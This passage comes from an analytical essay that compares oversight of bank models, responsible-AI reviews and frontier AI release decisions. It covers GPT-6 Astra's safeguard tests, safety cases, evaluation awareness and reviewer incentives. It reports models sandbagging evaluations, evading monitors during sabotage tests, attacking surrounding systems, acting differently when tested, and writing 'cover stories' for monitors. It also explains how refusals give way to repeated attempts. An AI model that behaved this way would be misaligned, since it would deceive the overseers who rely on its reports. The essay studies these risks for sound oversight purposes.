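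The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The new rule took effect on 21 July. Fair-housing groups and others had sued in Washington in May but did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, so the new rule applies to lenders while the case continues. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed another suit on 29 October.

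Two companies that help lenders test for bias joined the Washington case because they expect to lose business. The old rule made lenders liable for discriminatory effects, which gave them a good reason to test their algorithms for accidental bias, but it didn't explicitly order tests. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* therefore overstates the change a little when it says banks will no longer have a legal duty to test. Lenders also remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out.

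If the change makes accidental discrimination in card lending less likely to lead to a fine, a model risk manager working to SR 26-2 has less reason to check for it, and more of that work falls to the responsible-AI team.

### European duties and voluntary standards

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, check the data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and make sure people can oversee it. A bank that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name would be both a provider and a deployer. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a deployer must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who could be harmed and how they can complain.

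The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, citing delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among the affected uses.

Two voluntary documents cover similar ground. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, has four functions:

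- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible.
- **Map:** work out the context and the risks.
- **Measure:** test for those risks.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about them.

Microsoft organises its process around these functions. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, which includes assessing an AI system's effects on individuals and society. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets the standard.

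The AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 would all lead the bank to look for bias, but none sets a numerical threshold for judging whether 0.70 is acceptable. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the bank has a process for making such decisions, but a bank could follow that process properly and still choose a poor fairness standard.

### Late reviews and unreliable answers

Critics often complain that responsible-AI reviews come too late and depend on the product team's goodwill. Both problems arise partly from how the reviews are done. If the bank waits until a week before launch to compare approval rates, it has no time to build another formula, so reviewers can do little more than add a warning. And if the product team describes the agent as "customer support" on the intake form without mentioning that it changes credit limits, reviewers may never compare approval rates.

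Microsoft's recent changes address some of this. Its intake form asks for facts, and a question like "Can this system change a customer's credit limit?" is harder to answer misleadingly than "Is this system high-risk?" The company has also added quality checks on how it routes products and involves reviewers earlier in development. It would help to know how often those checks move a product to a stricter review. A bank could also compare each form with the list of tools the agent can use. A tool called "change credit limit" would show that the agent has this ability even if the product team left it off the form.

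## How does a frontier developer decide that a model can be released?

A bank's reviewers can see what an agent is able to do from its list of tools. A frontier developer has no such list for a new model, because customers will connect the model to tools and use it in ways that nobody at the company has thought of. The model lacks most of what makes a bank's validation informative, including a stated use, so the developer starts with a list of harms it considers too severe to risk. It decides how capable a model would have to be to cause each harm and tests for those capabilities. If the model has them, the developer adds and tests safeguards, writes up its reasoning, and either releases the model or holds it back.

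### Dangers and thresholds

Developers set out these steps in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version in early December. It has thresholds for four dangers:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team needs to develop a new weapon of this kind, with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
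- AI systems that people rely on heavily could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could do the work of large research teams, or greatly speed it up, in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets a High and a Critical level for each. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite was under way by August 2026. OpenAI still used the framework to judge a new model that September. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in September 2025 it added one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

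The lists overlap, but each company chooses its own. Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which were the main reason OpenAI delayed its new model.

Some thresholds are also much easier to test than others. Testers can give a model a software flaw and see whether the model can exploit it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to test. It is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, so at double the pace it would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

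In the system card (test report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote on 9 November that it did not think the model had met this threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for investors, the company said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the prospectus relies on what Anthropic expects from future models. The policy allows this because it only requires the company to "observe or expect" the faster pace. Five days earlier, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help,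 whereas a bank can count its trading exceptions and look up which zone it is in.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026.

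OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gives the evidence that led the company to the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data. So OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests by experts, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

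The definition refers to "many" systems, while OpenAI describes only a few, so OpenAI still had to use judgement in assigning the rating. It chose the more cautious reading, which required it to add safeguards inside the company as well as for customers.

### Testing the safeguards

A person could misuse Astra, or Astra could attack something without anyone asking it to. Against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added software that screens conversations, and initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Against misalignment, it changed the training and added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The main results, from *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compare the model with its predecessor:

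| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses harmful cyber requests written to get round its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Resists instructions hidden in material it reads | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Tries to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |
| Serious misalignment flags on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half the baseline |

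An attacker may get past a refusal rate of 91.5% by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. If screening software stopped 95% of the harmful answers that got past the model, that chance would fall to about 4%, but it would be 35% over 100 attempts. The developer therefore also needs to notice people who keep trying, and OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk. Its system card includes a test that the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

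The hidden-instruction test matters most to the hypothetical bank because its agent reads whatever customers send. If the bank's attackers resembled those in OpenAI's test, 10,000 such attacks would succeed about 377 times against the older model and 21 times against Astra. The bank also has to plan for interruptions, because a task run through its own software stops if OpenAI's monitor flags a problem. This could happen after the agent has told a customer about her new limit but before it has changed the limit.

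These safeguards have drawbacks. Constantin puts the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. The restrictions will also block some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out.

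OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. In most of these tests, people told the model to hide something, so the results show that it can do this, not that it tends to. But OpenAI relies partly on this kind of monitoring and now has less reason to trust it.

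### Release or hold back

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra with restrictions. By then, Astra was already in use inside the company, where the new rules required alignment tests and a period of restricted use before wider access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections, because a dangerous model could do harm at any of them.

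Anthropic publishes a system card for each model and a Risk Report every three to six months. In the Risk Report, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

This leaves more to judgement than Anthropic's original policy did. In that 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It promises that if it clearly has the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic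 risk is contained. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and an independent trust must also approve.

The argument about competitors is serious, but any developer in a race can make it, and each one that decides to continue strengthens it for the others. Anthropic has nevertheless shown that it will sometimes stop alone. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down.

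### Three arguments for release

Developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not cause it even if it could.

To show that a model cannot do a harmful task, testers have to try hard to get its best performance. They give it good tools, switch off its refusals and let experts help it, because a poor score might otherwise only reflect weak testing. If the model still fails at something easier than the harmful task, the argument is strong. This argument also takes the least work, because the developer needs no safeguards against weapon-building if the model cannot build a weapon.

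The argument weakens as models improve, partly because they become more dangerous. Tests also become too easy, as ExploitBench did, and customers may build better tools after release than the testers had. A capable model might also hide what it can do. Concealment could not have made OpenAI rate Astra's cyber abilities too low, because OpenAI had given them the highest rating, but it matters more when a model scores below a threshold. Anthropic expects the argument against sabotage to rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities at first, and later to need monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about the model's tendencies.

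When a developer relies on safeguards, it needs evidence that skilled people and software have tried to defeat them. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find at least as many significant weaknesses in its weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. It compared the two on its biological weapons safeguards, using bounties that ran from April to September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met in October. The comparison is useful because a safeguard may hold only because the attackers who tested it were weak. Knowing how many weaknesses both methods missed would be even more useful.

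Evidence that a model would not choose to do harm is the hardest to get. Developers test its behaviour, examine how they trained it and look inside the network for signs of unwanted goals. The table includes two behavioural tests of Astra. In the one modelled on the Hugging Face breach, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems. On ordinary coding tasks, it still received serious flags, though about half as many as its predecessor. It may have learned to avoid situations that resemble a famous incident more thoroughly than it learned to stay within its instructions. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

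Developers usually combine all three arguments. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is capable of some sabotage, a 2% chance that it would attempt it, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would miss it. If these are independent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But a model capable of the sabotage may also be good at avoiding detection. If the safeguards would miss half of that model's attempts, the risk is one in 200.

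Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this structure, with eight main claims about misalignment. It argues that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. But it rates the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against such pervasive misalignment, so it relies heavily on the claim that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely in the first place.

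Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, if models generally behave better when they recognise a test, both the experience of earlier models and the latest tests are weaker evidence.

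### When the model recognises the test

Li and colleagues found with EvalDetectBench that leading models can tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Before a release, developers also need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

A simple formula gives the worst case. Let *m* be how often a model would misbehave in real use and *a* the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, the developer will observe misbehaviour at a rate of:

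(1 − *a*)*m*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognised 80% of tests, it would misbehave in only 1% of all tests. If it recognised every test, the developer would see no misbehaviour.

Real models are probably somewhere between this and complete indifference to testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason about rules against covert behaviour. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the result as a reduction in scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But OpenAI and Apollo also found that models acted covertly less often when they realised they were being tested, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

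OpenAI measures how often Astra's written reasoning discusses being graded or monitored. It pays particular attention to cases where the model acts on such thoughts in a way that makes the test result misleading. In the same September update, OpenAI stressed that it measures only what the model writes down. Astra also tends to reveal less in its reasoning than its predecessor, so a low count could mean that it rarely thinks about being tested or that it rarely writes those thoughts down.

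Developers can reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by making tests more like real work. For this reason, OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks is probably more informative than another set of invented dilemmas. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats the problem as solved, and Anthropic's Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

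### Safety cases and their critics

Safety engineers write a safety case to explain why test results are good enough, because a list of results doesn't include that reasoning. Britain's Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. Researchers began to adapt it to frontier models in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks.

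Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, presented a critique of this work at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. They support the idea but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Their main objection is that researchers typically wait until a model is finished, then test it and argue that it is safe to deploy because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by citing the decisions they made throughout its design as well as its test results.

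Feakins and colleagues also object to how researchers choose hazards. One influential proposal counts only harms that involve billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether giving a model slightly the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. In one published example, a claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it.

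Their alternative is a case study with two hazardous events. In one, a model gains capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. Their diagram of the argument starts with the goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it, each hazard has its own goals for development, deployment and the period after deployment, and each of these goals is supported by evidence.

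For weapons, the developer would first ask where the model's capability comes from. It comes partly from relevant information in the training data, and there is too much data to remove all of that information. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse, acknowledges that this is imperfect, and adds further protections. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk must then do so in writing. That risk includes the side effects this kind of training can have, such as making the model more likely to flatter users.

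The case study is a sketch assembled from existing research. It has no measurements from a particular model and doesn't establish that the evidence at the bottom of the diagram is strong enough to support the goal at the top. Still, it is a useful comparison for OpenAI's account of Astra. OpenAI changed the training data, the grading during training, the security of the model's files and the rules for internal use, which covers much of what Feakins and colleagues recommend doing before release. But OpenAI doesn't explain how a 91.5% refusal rate and the other results show that the risk is small enough. A safety case would have to state how many attackers OpenAI expects, how often they will try, and how much the other safeguards catch.

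### Are the older methods suitable?

Developers can reply that safety engineers' methods assume a stable system and a known list of hazards. Anthropic makes part of this argument in its policy. It writes that AI is changing too fast for it to specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will be enough. It also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

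The reply has some support from safety engineers. Khlaaf notes that many hardware methods rely on known rates of random failure. For example, an engineer who has watched thousands of identical valves can estimate how often one will stick. Software fails because of its design, so it can fail every time the same conditions occur. Khlaaf considers the hardware methods even less suitable for AI than for other software. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier models.

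It works less well against the rest of their critique. A hazard log, in which engineers record each danger and what they have done about it, is most useful when new dangers keep appearing. Britain also adopted nuclear safety cases less than ten years after its first commercial reactor opened, so the industry did not need to be mature to use them. But inspectors could rely on a reactor to behave the same way during an inspection as at other times, which may not be true of an AI model.

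British safety law also requires the people responsible for a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop only when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Under this rule, a developer that already spends an extra 20% on monitoring would have to explain why it should not spend 30%. It could do that without knowing the exact chance of a catastrophe, but it would need some idea of how much the extra monitoring would help.

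## Who can stop a release, and what does it cost them?

Someone has to ask the developer why it should not spend more, and be able to delay the release until the answer is good enough. In all three professions, that person usually works for the organisation whose system she reviews. The organisation sets her pay, decides whether to promote her, and may lose money when she delays a release.

A validator at the hypothetical bank might think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious fault, which would cost the bank $50 million. Another month of testing would find the fault but cost $1 million in lost business. The bank should want the extra month, because it avoids an expected loss of $5 million. But if the validator insists on the delay, she annoys the head of the card business and perhaps loses $5,000 of her bonus. If she wrongly approves the model, she could lose $100,000 in future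 pay, but only if somebody traces the fault to her review. If there is a 20% chance of that, her expected loss from approving is 0.1 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $2,000, so approving is better for her.

More generally, a purely selfish reviewer objects only if:

*pqy* > *n*

Here *p* is the chance of a fault, *q* the chance that someone traces it to the reviewer, *y* what she loses if they do, and *n* what she loses by objecting. Reviewers also have consciences and professional pride, which these variables leave out. An employer that wants honest reviews can lower *n* by protecting people who object, and raise *q* by recording who approved what and why. It can't raise *y* very far, because one person has only a job, some savings and a reputation to lose, whether her mistake costs a bank $50 million or helps someone kill thousands of people.

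### The three lines in a bank

Banks divide responsibility among three "lines". The first is the business that builds or uses a model, and it owns the risk. The second is the independent risk staff, including model risk managers, who normally answer to the chief risk officer. The third is internal audit, which normally answers to a committee of the board. SR 26-2, the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and other agencies, says auditors generally should not repeat the validation. They check whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. At the hypothetical bank, the auditor would check that the validator tested the scoring formula and that the card business obeyed the conditions she set.

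Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, and standing is the hardest to show on an organisation chart. A validator may understand the formula perfectly and report to someone outside the card business, but she can't challenge it effectively if the head of cards can phone the chief executive and launch it anyway. To judge her standing, it helps to know who sets her bonus, whether a model can go live without her signature, and whether the chief risk officer has ever backed a refusal that cost the bank a lot of money.

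A count of refusals would also be useful, but it could be low either because developers ignore the validators or because they expect a tough review and fix their models beforehand.

Hiring outsiders doesn't remove the problem, because the bank decides whether to hire them again. The agencies expect banks to oversee outside reviewers properly, and mention conflicts of interest that arise when developers and validators have different incentives, but leave each bank to resolve those conflicts.

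### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had most of this structure in 2012, but its Chief Investment Office still lost about $6.2 billion. The office invested the bank's surplus deposits and also traded credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. One of its traders in London held such large positions that people in the market called him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the losses, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in 2013.

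*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) reports that the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row in January 2012. The office changed the model, though it could have reduced its positions instead. On 30 January its reported risk appeared to halve, from $132 million to $66 million according to Senate investigators. This put the office back under its limit, and the traders kept adding to a portfolio that grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months, measured by the net face value of its contracts.

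The person who built the new model reported to a trader. On 23 January that trader told the modeller by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the bank's own report, which found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because of this pressure and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. One obvious flaw was that somebody had to copy data by hand from one Excel spreadsheet to another to run the model.

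A spreadsheet also contained a wrong formula, which the bank partly blamed in its report, according to Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013). The modeller meant to measure how far a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the right answer is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved every movement, which made the portfolio look much less volatile than it was. Staff had expected the new model to produce lower figures anyway, so the error may not explain the whole drop.

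The bank soon found that it had implemented the new model incorrectly, and went back to the old one. A correct model would probably have kept the office above its limit, though it would not have made the trades profitable. Someone senior would then have had to order the traders to cut their positions or openly allow them to keep going.

All of this happened even though there were people with the right to object. The model reviewers did not work for the traders, and SR 11-7, which gives detailed advice on independence, was nine months old. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits in the first four months of the year. Internal audit criticised the office's controls at the end of March, after the portfolio had tripled. The OCC had received reports of the January breach and the new model but did not follow them up.

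The bank later agreed to pay $920 million to American and British authorities and halved its chief executive's pay for 2012, and the head of the office stepped down. In January, though, the reviewers faced an impatient trading desk, and these penalties were only a remote possibility.

### For and against the looser guidance

Both supporters and critics of SR 26-2 can cite the London Whale. A supporter would point out that the reviewers were in the right place on the organisation chart and still approved a bad model, so the agencies are right to put the rigour of a review above the structure around it. A bank with only three quantitative staff may get a good review by having one of them check another's work. The detailed rules could also lead a larger bank to spend money on reporting lines when it needs better validators.

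The statement that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism also has a precedent in rules that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies adopted in 2021 and cite in a footnote to the statement. Those rules told examiners not to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, which at the time included SR 11-7.

A critic would answer that an examiner can easily see whether validators report to traders, but has to redo much of a review to judge its rigor. The looser wording also takes a useful argument away from validators, who could once say under pressure that regulators expected an independent review every year. Now the head of cards can reply that the guidance sets no such interval and isn't enforceable. That raises *n*, what a validator stands to lose by objecting, even though no one at the bank decided to raise it.

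Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She worries that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

The supporters seem right about what makes a review good, and the critics about what protects the reviewer. A well-run bank will keep backing its validators regardless of the guidance. A bank whose traders pressure the validators has less reason to back them, and its validators need outside support most.

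The agencies' exclusion of simple spreadsheet arithmetic could also create a loophole. The London Whale model would still count as a model because it used statistical theory to estimate risk. But a trader in a hurry might describe each of its spreadsheets separately, and each could then pass for simple arithmetic.

### Responsible-AI staff

Responsible-AI reviewers usually have no one like a bank examiner whose authority they can invoke. For a 2021 study, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did this work in industry. Many of them were reacting to bad publicity or complaints, and some did the work on top of their official jobs. Their employers often judged performance by measures that had little to do with the work, such as growth in a product's use. Someone who spent a month finding that a product treated one group badly might therefore have nothing to put in an annual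 review.

Sanna Ali and colleagues found much the same when they interviewed 25 AI ethics workers for a 2023 paper. Companies organised work around product launches and numerical targets, and ethics workers struggled to express their concerns in those terms. They often had to win over product teams one at a time, and frequent reorganisations destroyed the relationships they had built. Raising problems was also personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised groups. Both samples are small, and people with grievances may be more willing to give interviews. But the two studies agree with each other and with Metcalf and colleagues' earlier account of "ethics owners".

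Since then, some companies have involved fewer people. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated questions. That October it laid off staff in its risk organisation. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded a small team that promoted the company's mission of benefiting humanity and moved its members to other work.

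Microsoft has gone in a somewhat different direction, since it automates intake but still sends sensitive uses to human reviewers.

Automating a review can sometimes protect its independence. Managers can pressure a human reviewer by threatening their bonus, and using a questionnaire instead removes that pressure. A rule that blocks launches until someone tests for bias also applies to launches the chief executive favours. But a questionnaire covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and anyone who can edit the rule can remove it.

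Reviewers in this profession face the weakest consequences for wrongly approving a release. Losses on a trading desk show up in the accounts, but if the hypothetical bank's agent refuses 200 reliable customers because of how they write, each customer can see only their own refusal. Perhaps nobody will ever trace the pattern to the reviewer who missed it.

### Frontier developers

Frontier safety researchers have two advantages over bank validators. They are scarce, so a rival would probably hire them quickly, and they can build their reputations by publishing evidence that a model behaves badly. A validator who finds a serious flaw in a mortgage model can seldom tell anyone outside the bank. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in 2024, wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic.

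Leaving has a drawback as a way to object, though, because the company loses a critic and can carry on. The employer also controls much of what researchers may publish while they stay. A paper about a weakness the company can't fix could delay a product, while one about a weakness it has already fixed does its reputation little harm. A researcher who expects trouble may therefore choose to write about the fixed one.

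Owning shares in their employer adds to the pressure on safety researchers not to recommend a delay. Suppose a researcher owns $3 million of stock, and delaying a model by three months would lower the share price by 5%. The delay would cost her $150,000 on paper, and her colleagues would lose money too. If she also thinks a competitor will release something similar next month, she may doubt that the delay would make anyone safer.

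OpenAI's board had formal power without standing. In November 2023 it used its full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, at a time when many hoped to sell shares in a planned deal, and Altman was back within a week. The board had not accused him of releasing an unsafe model, and employees had reasons besides money for supporting him. But a board that can't remove a chief executive may also find it hard to overrule him about a release.

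Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested shares. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report certain catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify.

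Because Anthropic's shares are listed on the stock market, it is also subject to a different law, which bars listed American companies from punishing staff who report securities fraud. That engineer might therefore be better protected if she reported that the company had misled investors about a dangerous model than if she reported a danger the company had described honestly.

Many staff now seem to have the kind of doubts these protections are for. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve this, while others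 want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

The anonymous sources may not represent staff as a whole, since worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But they could lose their jobs for talking, and neither company's reply disputed that the problem was serious. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. So staff and executives may mostly agree about the danger but disagree about how much one company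 should give up while others continue.

Mills also reports a debate about keeping the strongest models for internal use only. This would stop customers from misusing them, but it would also leave fewer people who could object. No bank would validate the model for its own purposes, and outside researchers would see it only if the developer gave them access. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

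Outsiders can find problems that insiders have missed or could not get fixed, as METR did in October 2026 when it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, but they depend on the developer for access. Within a week of Mills's article, Anthropic announced an expensive pause in releases. That decision came from the top of the company, so it doesn't show that a safety researcher could have stopped a release the chief executive wanted.

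### Are the checks a ritual?

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power gave a name to the suspicion that much of this checking is for show. He described how audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could rarely judge the quality of teaching or surgery themselves, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling quality, and the organisation learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. This gave everyone some comfort, whether or not the teaching had improved. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually called for more audits.

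Power warned that a check can become detached from what it is supposed to check, though he did not think all audits were useless. One way to test for this is to look for decisions that the check changed against somebody's wishes, and for ways that later events could prove the checker wrong.

Bank validation does fairly well on that test, at least for ordinary models. If a trading model produces ten exceptions in a year, the bank's capital requirement rises however good the paperwork is, and a credit model's predictions can be compared with actual defaults. Internal audit is much closer to what Power described, since auditors mostly examine whether other people have done their checks. The London Whale model had an approval on file, and the approval did harm because people later in the process could rely on it. Power's theory also helps explain why the 2026 guidance is awkward to supervise,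 since an examiner can audit an organisation chart far more easily than the rigour of someone's thinking.

Responsible-AI reviews are more exposed to Power's criticism, because later outcomes rarely show that a review was wrong. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 examines its management system, which is almost exactly the kind of audit Power wrote about. But Microsoft's reviews have changed some products, including Copilot Health and the company's image generator. Microsoft chose those examples itself, so they don't show how often reviews lead to changes.

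Frontier developers face the same accusation under the name "safetywashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". Roytburg and Miller mention it as a criticism of researchers who treat alignment as something to verify with benchmarks and red-teaming, when those tests are only proxies for the values people care about. Richard Ren and colleagues defined the term more precisely in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

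At that correlation, differences in general capability account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in safety scores. A developer could then train a bigger model, do no extra safety work, and truthfully announce a better safety score. The improvement might still be worthwhile, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. But it would be misleading to present the score as evidence that safety research is keeping up with capability. Other benchmarks in the study did not follow this pattern, so this criticism has to be made one benchmark at a time.

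A developer is harder to accuse of safetywashing when it gives something up for safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their recent pauses. But spending money on a safeguard doesn't prove that it works, and some of the checks may be weaker than they look. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a "cover story" that satisfies the people monitoring them. Power worried about organisations that write records for their auditors. A model that writes its reasoning for its monitor creates the same problem, because the record looks complete but contains very little information. A developer can measure the problem by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor catches it.

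## Which bank methods could frontier developers use?

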